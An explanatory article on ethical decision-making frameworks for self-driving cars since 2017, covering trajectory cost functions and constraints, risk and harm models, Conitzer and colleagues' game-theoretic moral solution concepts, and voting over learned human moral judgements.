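# Ethical decision-making frameworks for autonomous vehicles since 2017

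## How a self-driving car chooses a manoeuvre, and where duties conflict

In an autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes instead of a human driver. An ethical decision-making framework for such a car is a formal method for choosing a manoeuvre when people's interests or two duties conflict. For example, keeping a safe distance from a cyclist can mean crossing a solid line towards oncoming traffic. Since 2017, philosophers, computer scientists and vehicle engineers have proposed several such methods. They disagree about which considerations should come first, who should decide that, and how much of an ethical principle engineers can preserve in code.

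Driverless taxis run as a regular service in cities in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, while operators in Germany still test with safety staff on board, according to inSüdthüringen's *Autonomes Fahren*. The main American operator, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Tesla carries riders only in Texas and Florida, and had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles on the Texas register in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The Chinese company Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go fleet drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026. In November California banned Waymo's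 driverless cars from its freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), but continued rides on city streets.

### From sensors to steering

The software repeats the same steps many times a second, starting with sensing. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company's cars combine three kinds of sensor. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar measures the shape of the surroundings by laser, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. The software merges these signals into a picture of the scene, with the position, speed and type of each object.

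The car then predicts where other people will be in a second or two, so that it can fit its movements to theirs. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents an open-source system in which a neural network estimates the most likely path of every other road user, along with a probability distribution that shows how likely they are to be at different positions around that path. The software compares this distribution with the car's own planned positions and uses the shapes of the car and the other road user to calculate a probability of collision for each moment.

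The planner, the part of the software that decides how the car moves, then generates candidate trajectories and picks one. A trajectory is the car's planned path and its speed at each moment, usually for the next few seconds. Two trajectories can follow the same line on the road and differ only in when the car brakes. Planners produce candidates in different ways. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates motion planning, which finds an initial collision-free path, from trajectory optimisation, which refines that path into a smooth one the machine can physically follow. Geisslinger and colleagues instead sample many trajectories from a fixed scheme, score them all and execute the best.

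The car follows the chosen trajectory for one time step, then the planner starts again with new sensor data, so most of each plan is never carried out. An ethical framework that governs how trajectories are scored therefore affects ordinary driving as well as emergencies. For example, a small preference for giving cyclists more room will change the car's path long before a collision is likely.

Commercial systems have moved away from a row of separate modules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model that takes in sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then verifies. The order of the steps is still recognisable in this description, which is the company's own account of its system.

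### Cost functions and constraints

A planner compares trajectories using a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and picks the one with the lowest number. Geisslinger and colleagues add up terms for risk, comfort (hard acceleration and jerks count against a trajectory) and mobility (progress towards the destination). Engineers set the weight of each term. If they double the weight on risk and leave the others alone, the car will wait longer behind a slow cyclist before it overtakes. The weights therefore determine how much one person's safety counts against another person's time, whether or not anyone has discussed it in those terms.

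Costs alone would let a large enough gain in speed pay for anything. Engineers therefore add constraints, conditions that a trajectory must meet. In the formulation of *Closing the Loop* (2025) the planner looks for the sequence of states z (position, speed and so on) and control inputs u (steering, braking) that minimises

J₀(z₀, u₀) + J₁(z₁, u₁) + … + Jₙ(zₙ)

where each J is the cost at one time step and the last term is the cost of where the car ends up. The minimum counts only if every state follows from the one before by the physics of the vehicle, and if all states and inputs stay within permitted sets. Those sets can express the limits of the brakes and steering, traffic rules, and the avoidance of collisions.

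The planner may never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one, for which engineers add a penalty to the cost function. Physical limits such as tyre grip are always hard, whereas designers must decide whether each traffic rule is hard or soft. The planner will break a soft rule whenever the advantage of doing so outweighs the penalty. If too many rules are hard, however, the planner can reach a situation in which no trajectory satisfies them all and it has nothing to execute.

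Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting trajectories into levels of validity. They set a maximum acceptable risk, and the planner must choose a valid trajectory below that limit if one exists. In their example, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit and staying behind them is possible, so the car stays behind. If no trajectory is valid, the planner may exceed the limit, but its cost function then counts only risk, not comfort or mobility, until valid trajectories are available again.

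Waymo's validation layer, which the company describes as a hard backstop, checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". Waymo does not explain in either account what happens when every proposal violates a constraint or law. The car also may not carry a short formula that an outsider could read. Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding and penalising the model's actions in simulation. Much of the weighing that an explicit cost function would do on the road then happens during training, and the result is stored in the model's parameters.

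### Harm and risk

Most of the ethical argument concerns risk, one of the three costs. Harm is the estimated severity of a person's injury if a collision happens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by that harm. If a car passes a cyclist with a collision probability of 1 in 1,000, and a collision would do harm of 0.5, the cyclist's risk is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. A bump at walking pace, with a probability of 1 in 100 and harm of 0.05, gives the same risk. A planner that uses only risk treats the two as equal, so anyone who wants to give the more severe injury extra weight has to add it separately.

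Estimating harm in advance is hard, and the planner has only milliseconds for it. The model of Geisslinger and colleagues starts from the sudden change in speed, Δv, that each party would undergo. That change equals the speed at which the two close on each other, multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car strikes a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 94% of the closing speed and the car about 6%. An S-shaped curve then turns the change in speed into harm:

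H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, with c₂ representing the part of the body or vehicle that takes the impact, and based the scale on the probability of at least a serious injury. They fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them. The model excludes property damage, age and gender. These exclusions are moral choices as well as simplifications. Including age could improve injury predictions, but it would also bias the planner in favour of steering towards young, robust people.

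No planner can eliminate risk. A car that refused to accept any risk of collision would never leave the kerb, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. So someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it.

### Three kinds of conflict

Duties can conflict in everyday driving, as when a cyclist rides at 15 km/h in a narrow lane beside a solid centre line, which drivers generally may not cross. The car can squeeze past within the lane, cross the line and leave a generous gap, or stay behind, perhaps for several minutes, while a queue forms. Nobody need be hurt, but each option compromises clearance, the road marking or the flow of traffic, all of which a good driver is supposed to respect. The outcome largely depends on how engineers classify the rules. If both the solid line and the minimum clearance are hard constraints, the car stays behind for as long as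 the line lasts. If the line is a soft constraint, the car crosses as soon as the penalty for crossing falls below the penalty for delay, provided that the oncoming lane is clear enough.

Conflicts over how to share risk arise even where no rule is at stake. A car passing between a cyclist on its right and an oncoming van on its left can legally shift 20 centimetres either way. Moving left lowers the risk to the cyclist but raises it for the van's driver and the car's passengers. The same encounter can also carry different risks for the people in it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: a collision with a car injures a cyclist far more than the people in the car, and a driver who has the self-driving car in a blind spot has much less information about its next move than the car's own planner does.

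Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the effects of this in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merging points and on a highway. They ran one planner with three different risk costs: the risk to the car itself, the risk to others, and the average of the two. At a T-junction, the version that used only the car's own risk turned left ahead of the approaching traffic, while the other two stopped and let a vehicle pass. Compared with that version, the one that used the average raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered each other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. The version that used only the risk to others produced the highest total risk, because it shifted so much risk to the car.

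The averaging planner helps other people because the researchers programmed it to take them into account. The more informative result is the size of the trade-off, a modest loss for the car in return for a larger gain for others. That result comes from a simplified simulation in which the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set the uncertainty about each vehicle's movements by hand.

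A crash dilemma is a situation in which every available manoeuvre harms someone or puts someone at serious risk. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. On a dry road the car needs about 12 metres to stop, even if the brakes act at once, so it will hit the pedestrian at nearly 30 km/h if it brakes in a straight line. There is an oncoming car to the left and a cyclist to the right. Researchers dispute how often real traffic produces such cases and whether engineers should design for them. The planner developed by Geisslinger and colleagues needs no special programme for a crash dilemma. When no valid trajectory remains, it ranks the invalid ones by risk alone.

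### Consequences, duties and fault

Philosophers describe the difference between the braking car and the swerving one in several ways. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best expected results, so the car should take the trajectory expected to cause the least harm overall. Deontology, the ethics of duty, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results overall, because they break a rule or violate a person's claim not to be used or endangered. Cost functions suit consequentialism and hard constraints suit deontology, but the match is loose, because an engineer can add a penalty for breaching a duty to a cost function, and can adopt a hard speed limit purely for its good results.

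Many deontologists also distinguish doing harm from allowing it. If the car brakes in its lane and still strikes the pedestrian, it has failed to prevent a harm already on its way, whereas swerving into the cyclist creates a new danger for somebody who was safe. People who accept the distinction hold that the swerve needs a much stronger justification than a slightly lower total of expected harm.

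The distinction between acts and omissions is hard to apply to software. A human driver who freezes has arguably done nothing, whereas a planner generates "brake in lane" as one candidate among many and selects it by the same calculation as any other. Critics can conclude that a machine's choices are never omissions. Defenders can reply that the moral difference depends on whether the manoeuvre redirects a threat onto a person who was not under threat before, which a planner can compute, and not on whether the driver physically moves.

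A road user is at fault if they created the danger by breaking a rule or acting carelessly. Fault differs from causation, because a careful driver can help cause a crash without being to blame for it. Geisslinger and colleagues let the planner give somewhat less weight to the risk to a road user who is responsible for the situation, partly for fairness and partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping out because they know the car will stop. They never let the discount reach 100%, since the planner would then give that person's safety no weight. Even a partial discount is open to objection when the person in the road is a child.

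### Choices made in advance

A human driver who meets the pedestrian has perhaps a second to respond, and courts and bystanders tend to judge what the driver does as a reaction. The designers of a self-driving car decide how it will respond months earlier, when they choose weights, constraints or training rewards, and their choice applies to every car that runs the software. They can consult lawyers, run simulations and write down their reasons, so they can hardly claim they had no time to think. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing safety, efficiency and ethics currently falls mainly to the designer. Some researchers would rather take the values from public surveys, and others from legislation.

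The main proposals differ in how designers should program the car to choose. In a paper for the 2017 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Conitzer and colleagues suggested extending game theory, the mathematics of interacting choices, so that what a player ought to do depends on what others have done as well as on payoffs. They also proposed an alternative, in which a computer learns from human judgements about particular cases. Advocates of fair risk distribution include risk-sharing principles in the cost function. Another group of engineers ranks driving rules by importance, so that the car breaks a less important rule before a more important one. A further proposal would hold the software to the legal duty of care that drivers already have, which is to act with reasonable care towards other road users.

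## The AAAI proposal of 2017: adding moral concepts to game theory

Researchers in artificial intelligence can often apply one solution to many problems. A better algorithm for planning under uncertainty can help both a warehouse robot and a hospital scheduler, because engineers state both tasks as maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) complained that moral decisions lack such a general method. They worried that engineers would have to build moral systems from ad hoc rules, with one set for a car that cannot avoid an accident and an unrelated set for software that matches kidney patients with donors.

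The group did not think expected utility alone would fill the gap. Most people think it wrong to kill a healthy patient for organs that would save two or even five others, although a count of lives favours it. Moral psychologists and philosophers explain such judgements by factors that a count leaves out, such as intent, rights, the role of a doctor, and the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The group wanted a theory that includes these factors and specifies, precisely enough for a machine and preferably in numbers, which actions are right or wrong in a wide range of situations.

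They proposed extending game theory with moral concepts and training a computer on human judgements about particular cases, and they thought the two approaches could complement each other. The five-page paper outlines a research programme, with no experiments or working system. Its game-theoretic half starts from a laboratory game about money.

### The trust game as a tree

Game theorists can draw a game as a tree, called its extensive form. At each branching point, one player chooses among the branches, which are the actions open to that player. Each end point, or leaf, lists a payoff for every player.

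In the trust game, player 1 receives $100. She may hand any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that part and gives it to player 2. Player 2 may then give player 1 any part of what he received. If she hands over $50, he gets $150. If he gives her $75 of that, she finishes with $125 and he with $75, so both gain.

To keep the tree small, Conitzer and colleagues let player 1 give only multiples of $50 and player 2 return only multiples of $100. That leaves seven leaves, with player 1's money first:

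- If she gives nothing, the game ends at (100, 0).
- If she gives $50, he chooses between (50, 150) and (150, 50).
- If she gives $100, he chooses among (0, 300), (100, 200), (200, 100) and (300, 0).

The standard way to solve such a tree is backward induction, which starts at the last choice and works back to the first. If each player cares only about their own money, Player 2, who moves last, does best by returning nothing, whatever he has received. Player 1 can foresee that giving any money would leave her with $50 or nothing, so she keeps the full $100. The solution is (100, 0), although both players would do better in some of the tree's other outcomes.

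In experiments that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995, however, subjects generally gave money in both roles. Economists often attribute such departures from theory to the limits of human reasoning, but Conitzer and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the game is so simple. They think that many people feel it is wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has trusted him, and that player 1 counts on that feeling.

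### Why altruism does not capture betrayal

Game theorists have an obvious reply. A player's utility need not be selfish, so they could give player 2 some concern for player 1 and solve the tree as before. Suppose he values each dollar in her hands at a fraction *a* of a dollar in his own:

U₂ = m₂ + a·m₁

where m₁ and m₂ are the final amounts. Returning one dollar changes his utility by a − 1. He therefore keeps everything if *a* is below 1 and returns everything if it is above 1, and he never has a reason to stop at a fair share.

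A more elaborate formula, such as one that penalises unequal outcomes, can produce a partial return, but it still cannot account for betrayal if it uses only the final amounts. If the experimenter simply gives player 2 $300, and player 1 has no money and no choice to make, player 2 can share with her in the same four ways as before, from (0, 300) to (300, 0). Any formula based on those amounts must rank them in the same order in both games. But keeping the $300 is at worst ungenerous when the money was a windfall, and it looks like a betrayal when player 1 has risked everything she had.

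Behavioural research supports the distinction. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* describes how Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser of Harvard developed the concept of "betrayal aversion", and quotes Bohnet as saying that people also care about "how outcomes came to be".

Conitzer and colleagues define the wrong more exactly as a betrayal in which one player knowingly puts another in a position either to benefit them both or to benefit himself even more while significantly hurting her, and he chooses the second. Each leaf of a game tree lies at the end of exactly one sequence of moves, so an engineer could subtract a penalty for betrayal directly at (0, 300), but only after identifying which leaves are betrayals. That depends on what player 1 could have secured without trusting anyone, which can be found only by solving the game. Conitzer and colleagues therefore argue that solving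 the game and assessing it morally must be intertwined, and they call for "moral solution concepts", rules for solving a game that include this assessment.

### Solve, revise the preferences, solve again

Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008) had already developed one such concept in *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*. As the 2017 paper summarises it, the method solves the game, modifies the players' preferences in the light of the solution, and repeats. After each round, player 2 wants player 1 to receive at least what she could have received in the previous solution, unless this would leave player 2 with less than he would have received in it. He therefore never has to make himself worse off in return for her trust.

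Applied to the seven-leaf tree, the summary gives these rounds:

| Round | What player 2 wants | His reply to $50 | His reply to $100 | What player 1 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As much money as possible | (50, 150) | (0, 300) | Gives nothing: (100, 0) |
| 2 | At least 100 for her, if he keeps at least 0 | (150, 50) | (100, 200) | Gives $50: (150, 50) |
| 3 | At least 150 for her, if he keeps at least 50 | (150, 50) | (200, 100) | Gives $100: (200, 100) |
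| 4 | At least 200 for her, if he keeps at least 100 | Cannot reach 200 | (200, 100) | Gives $100: (200, 100) |

In the fourth round nothing changes, so the process stops. Player 1 hands over everything, the experimenter triples it, and both players finish $100 better off than under backward induction. Player 2 still prefers more money to less. In round 2, for instance, he returns only $100 of his $300 because that is enough to repay what player 1 gave up.

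The result depends partly on the denominations of the banknotes. If player 2 could return any sum, in round 2 he would return exactly what player 1 gave, and she would finish with $100 whatever she did. She would be indifferent between giving nothing and giving everything, but he would be $200 better off if she gave everything. The summary does not specify how to break such a tie. Megiddo (2023), in *On “Indifference” and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, argues that such ties matter because the indifferent player's choice can greatly affect others, who may then act in ways that affect her. He proposes resolving them by looking at the other players' utilities, for example by a tit-for-tat principle. In the trust game, if player 1 broke the tie in favour of someone who repays her, she would give everything.

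Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues include a traffic example with the same structure, a "parking game" between two drivers, in their slides for *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. Their diagram appears to show player 1 waiting for a parking space and blocking player 2, who wants to get past. If she keeps waiting, she gets 3 and he gets 0. If she moves aside, he can drive past, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal the space, which gives her 0 and him 3. A selfish player 2 would steal the space, so player 1 stays where she is. After one revision, he wants her to receive at least 3, and driving past is his only action that achieves this. She can then safely move aside, and both do better than if she had kept blocking the road.

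Cooperation of this sort is common on the road. A cyclist gives up a safer position in the lane by pulling in towards the kerb to let a car by, or a driver leaves a gap for someone to merge. A car that exploited the courtesy by squeezing past or closing the gap might not break any traffic rule. Unlike a cost function that counts only present risk and delay, the moral solution concept explains why this would still be wrong.

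### The runaway train and the passive action

The concept is less useful when no player has trusted another. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a runaway train that will kill one innocent person, player 2, unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill player 3. In the slides, the payoffs are (0, −100, 0) if player 1 does nothing and (0, 0, −100) if player 1 diverts the train.

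Swapping the names of players 2 and 3 turns each branch of this tree into the other. The words on the branches, "do nothing" and "move train", are not formally part of the game, so any method that uses only the tree must treat the two actions alike. But many philosophers and other people distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and therefore think it wrong to divert the train when only one life is at stake either way.

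The proposed fix is a small one, in which the designer labels one action at every decision point as passive, such as leaving the train alone. This breaks the symmetry, so a moral solution concept can require a stronger justification for any other action.

The label needs a rule for how much stronger the justification must be, and Conitzer and colleagues do not propose one. A simple rule would permit an active option only if it saves at least, say, three times as many lives as it takes. This rule would forbid diverting a train from one person to another. But it would also permit a surgeon to kill one patient to save five, which the group had given as an example of what most people reject. Raising the required ratio above five would protect the patient, but would also forbid diverting a train from five people to one, which many people accept. To separate these two cases, a theory needs another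 idea, such as that the surgeon uses the patient's body as a means.

### Which action is passive in a moving car?

The train has an obvious default, whereas a car already in motion does not. Take again the pedestrian who steps out 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A cyclist is riding on the right, and a motorcyclist is following too closely. If the car is the only player who can still choose, the tree has one branching point and three branches. The risks below are invented for illustration:

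| Action | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Motorcyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Brake hard in lane | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Swerve right without braking | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

A planner that minimises total risk swerves into the cyclist's path. Suppose instead that one action is labelled passive, and the car may take an active option only if it at least halves the passive action's total risk. If braking is passive, a swerve would have to cut the total from 0.50 to 0.25, which it does not, so the car brakes. If keeping course is passive, an active option must cut the total from 0.80 to 0.40. Swerving does this and braking does not, so the car swerves. If keeping course is passive and the rule requires a cut of two thirds, neither swerving nor braking is allowed, and the car drives into the pedestrian at full speed.

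Keeping course is the literal counterpart of leaving the train alone, but the comparison is weak because the person at the switch did not set the train in motion, whereas the car's own speed and mass threaten the pedestrian. Continuing at 50 km/h is arguably running someone over rather than allowing an accident that someone else began. "Keeping course" is also ambiguous, because on a bend the car has to steer to stay on the road.

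Braking in lane fits intuition better, because it separates slowing down from steering at somebody new. But braking as hard as possible is still an action, and it is not always the safer default. If the object ahead is a plastic bag on a motorway, the only serious danger is the one that hard braking creates for the motorcyclist.

An engineer might instead define the passive action as whatever the car was already going to do, but would then have to fix that reference plan just before the danger appeared and keep it fixed until the danger had passed. Planners start again many times a second, so if the reference were updated each time, a car that began to swerve in one step would already be planning to swerve in the next. Continuing the swerve would then count as passive, even though the definition was meant to restrain swerving.

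With such a fixed reference, the planner no longer needs a single label and can compare each person's risk under a candidate trajectory with their risk under the reference plan. If the reference is keeping course, braking adds 0.20 to the motorcyclist's risk and swerving adds 0.35 to the cyclist's, while both reduce the pedestrian's risk. These figures show who would face a new danger, but not whether sparing the pedestrian justifies the added risk, or whether it matters that the motorcyclist chose to follow so closely.

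### From a game tree to a street

Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge several limits, the most obvious of which is that the 2008 concept covers only two players. Extending it to more raises a moral problem as well as a technical one. If a cyclist pulls in to let the car pass while an oncoming driver slows down to leave it room, the car may be able to return only one of the favours. The method would then have to rank their claims instead of protecting just one person's trust.

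The tree also grows fast. If five road users each choose among three manoeuvres four times in succession, it has 3²⁰ leaves, or about 3.5 billion. The method has to solve the tree more than once, but a planner has only milliseconds. Engineers could prune the tree or treat other road users as predictable objects. With the second option, the moral part of the method would no longer apply, because such objects cannot place trust in anyone.

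A second restriction is perfect information, which means that every player can see the full state of the game, as in chess. Traffic does not meet this condition, because drivers and pedestrians act at the same time and a parked van can hide one from the other. Game theorists model hidden facts with information sets, which are groups of decision points that a player cannot tell apart, and Conitzer and colleagues list games of this kind as a direction for research. In traffic the most important hidden fact is often a motive. A car can betray a cyclist only if the cyclist knowingly made room for it. A cyclist who moves left to avoid a pothole has done the car no favour, but the car's cameras record the same movement in both cases. The car would also need values for the payoffs. It can estimate a cyclist's injury from speed and mass, but it has no comparable way to measure how much half a minute's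 delay matters to the cyclist.

The group also considers desert, or what each person deserves. It suggests that a moral solution concept might already capture desert if it depends only on earlier moves in the game. Facts from outside the game, such as an earlier criminal conviction, would require extending the tree. On the road, which facts count as outside depends on where the tree starts. The motorcyclist's tailgating, for example, is left out of a tree that begins when the pedestrian steps out, but it would be a move in one that begins ten seconds earlier. Planning software mostly deals with what could happen next, so a car that took account of such conduct would have to keep a record of who had done what.

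A game tree alone also leaves out people's roles. The slides show a choice between saving one's own patient and saving someone else's, and these two actions look the same in the tree. A car's passengers are the nearest equivalent to one's own patients. The tree can show how much risk the passengers and a cyclist each face, but someone has to decide separately whether the carmaker owes its customers more than it owes the cyclist.

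The last difficulty the paper raises is framing. People judge the same dilemma differently when its wording changes or when they meet several dilemmas in a different order. A system would have to reproduce these shifts to predict human judgements, but avoid them to judge coherently. The planner takes numbers rather than verbal descriptions as input, which removes some of the problem. But its designers still choose where the tree begins and which action to call passive, and in the driving example the choice of passive action alone can turn the car towards the cyclist.

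### What came of it

The game-theoretic approach seems to have led to little further work. Duke University's *Publications of Vincent Conitzer* lists no title from 2009 to 2024 that continues the 2008 concept, although titles are weak evidence of papers' contents. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) addresses a related problem. It uses formal logic to define when an agent, or a coalition of agents, faces a dilemma, meaning that it must make a conscious choice about which of several statements will be true. The main result is a complete set of axioms for reasoning about such dilemmas in games with perfect information, including a limit on how much the agent must sacrifice. The definition could help an engineer recognise a dilemma, but not choose a manoeuvre.

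Conitzer later took a different approach to trust. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another, for example because the other's source code is known. Accurate prediction could make cooperation easier, but trust would then depend on that prediction, and the wrongness of betrayal would not change anyone's preferences. Being predictable also has a drawback. In a cartoon in Conitzer's slides *Social Choice for Moral AI*, one self-driving car asks another whether tailgating would make its occupant take back control and pull over.

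In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study people who send representatives to play a game for them. They look for changes to the representatives' goals that leave every original player at least as well off. Like the 2008 concept, this approach changes preferences to reach a better outcome, but it does not depend on who trusted whom.

None of these papers extends the moral solution concept to a road with many users whose intentions are hidden. Conitzer's slides present later work on moral AI, which covers kidney exchange, learning from people's judgements and combining their votes. That work belongs to the machine-learning route.

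## Learning moral judgements from people and combining them

As a second approach, Conitzer and colleagues proposed training a program on people's judgements of particular dilemmas so that it can assess dilemmas that nobody has judged.

In 2017, software could not reliably interpret a dilemma written in ordinary language, so the group proposed describing each action by a list of features. For a car about to crash, these could include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. To cover other fields, they also suggested more abstract features from moral psychology, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. A classifier trained on these lists would sort actions into right and wrong, while a regression would estimate how wrong each action is. A car in a crash dilemma needs the regression, because a classifier may label every available manoeuvre wrong and the planner still has to choose one.

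This approach can also use the game-theoretic one, by adding a verdict such as "this action betrays someone who made room" to its list of features. If people's judgements still differ systematically from the predictions, the features are missing a consideration that affects those judgements.

### The case for asking people

Philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory from which an engineer could derive a planner's weights. If engineers fit the weights to thousands of recorded moral judgements instead of setting the weights themselves, outsiders can inspect the judgements, repeat the calculation and object to the result.

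People also agree about many cases without agreeing about theory. A consequentialist and a deontologist will both want the car to wait behind a cyclist rather than squeeze past at speed, though for different reasons. A model trained on their answers can use that agreement even if the dispute over theory is unresolved. It can also give weight to considerations that nobody thought to write down as a rule, as long as its input features record them.

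Conitzer and colleagues reject the objection that a program trained on human judgements can never be morally better than humans. They argue that people's "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" may cancel out when a system combines many views. They add that a learning algorithm may override some of the answers it was trained on, and may reveal general principles that people had not noticed in their own judgements.

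The first reply rests on simple probability. Suppose three people judge a case independently, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is then right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%, and a larger panel does better still. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right only about 35% of the time. Combining views therefore removes individual slips, such as misreading a diagram, and reinforces any prejudice that most people share. The calculation also assumes that a right answer exists apart from the vote. Anyone who thinks the vote itself settles what the car should do has no grounds for calling the minority's view a mistake.

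Conitzer and colleagues left open how to combine the moral judgements of people who disagree. A designer could adopt the values of one group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or use models of many people to simulate a vote on the options.

### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied the voting approach to self-driving cars. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide which of two groups a car with failed brakes should hit. The data set holds 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The researchers describe each option by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of 20 types of character (including a pregnant woman, a female doctor and a dog), and the total number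 of characters.

The researchers then fit a separate model to each person. Person *i* has a list of weights βᵢ, one for each feature, and the utility of an option x to that person is

Uᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x + noise

where βᵢ · x means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The noise follows a bell curve with variance ½ and allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the person prefers x to another option z is then

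P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two options have equal utility, the probability is 0.5. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. Statisticians call this the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

A car cannot consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers combine them in advance by averaging the weights:

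β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

On the road, the car computes β̄ · x for each option and chooses the option with the highest value. With ten options and 23 features, this takes 230 multiplications.

Voting rules often pick different winners from the same ballots, so it is not obvious that this shortcut amounts to a vote. Plurality counts only first places. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, and Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats head to head. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that all three rules accept the option with the highest average utility when the ballots come from the summary model.

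The proof relies on a property called swap-dominance. In the summary model, the noise is equally large for every option, so if braking has a higher average utility than swerving, every ranking with braking above swerving is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two exchanged. A voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, can then select swerving only if it also selects braking. The car can therefore choose the option with the highest average utility without holding a vote.

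The group also proved that, in this model, removing a losing option never changes the winner under the Borda count or Copeland's rule, although it can with ordinary ballots. This matters for a planner whose list of candidate trajectories changes many times a second. Without this property, the car could switch from braking to swerving only because a third, worse manoeuvre had become impossible.

### Three voters, worked by hand

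In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out ahead of the car, with a cyclist on the right and a motorcyclist close behind. Each action is described by two features, the total risk and the new risk it creates for people who would have been safe had the car kept its course. Three voters give these features the invented weights below, which are all negative or zero because risk is bad.

| | Weights (total risk, new risk) | Keep course (0.80, 0) | Brake in lane (0.50, 0.20) | Swerve right (0.35, 0.35) |
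|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | −12, 0 | −9.6 | −6.0 | −4.2 |
| Voter B | −8, −10 | −6.4 | −6.0 | −6.3 |
| Voter C | −4, −20 | −3.2 | −6.0 | −8.4 |
| Average | −8, −10 | −6.4 | −6.0 | −6.3 |

Voter B's utility for braking, for instance, is −8 × 0.50 − 10 × 0.20 = −6.0. This is 0.3 higher than B's utility for swerving, so the model predicts that B would choose braking with probability Φ(0.3), or about 62%.

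Voter A cares only about total risk and would swerve. Voter C objects most to endangering someone new and would keep course. Braking has the highest average utility, so the car brakes. An ordinary vote on the three most likely rankings gives the same result. With two points for first place and one for second, braking gets 4, swerving 3 and keeping course 2.

Suppose A answers more consistently, so that A's fitted weights double to −24 and 0. A's ranking and the points total stay the same, but the average weights become −12 and −10, which gives −9.6 for keeping course, −8.0 for braking and −7.7 for swerving. The car then swerves into the cyclist's path because A was more consistent. The theorem still holds, since it concerns ballots drawn from the summary model, but that model no longer represents the three people well.

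This could matter a good deal with real data. Fourteen answers cannot determine 23 weights, and many sets of weights may fit one person's answers perfectly. When they do, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so the size of a person's weights may depend on when the fitting procedure stops. The paper does not mention any limit on their size.

A designer might take medians instead, to reduce the influence of extreme voters. But medians can contradict each other, a problem Conitzer met in earlier work on societal trade-offs, in which people state how much of one harm is as bad as a unit of another. Suppose three people think one close pass of a cyclist is as bad as 1, 10 and 5 hard stops respectively, and one hard stop is as bad as 10, 1 and 5 minutes of delay. Both medians are 5, which implies that a close pass is as bad as 25 minutes of delay. But each person's own answers imply 10,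 10 and 25 minutes, with a median of 10. Averaging the weights avoids this contradiction because every option gets a single score on one scale.

### How accurate is it?

Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model with a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods produced the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little on this data set, and the problem of very consistent voters seems to have been rare or to have cancelled out. However, both methods rely on models of people's preferences, so the percentages do not measure agreement with what the 1.3 million people would have chosen.

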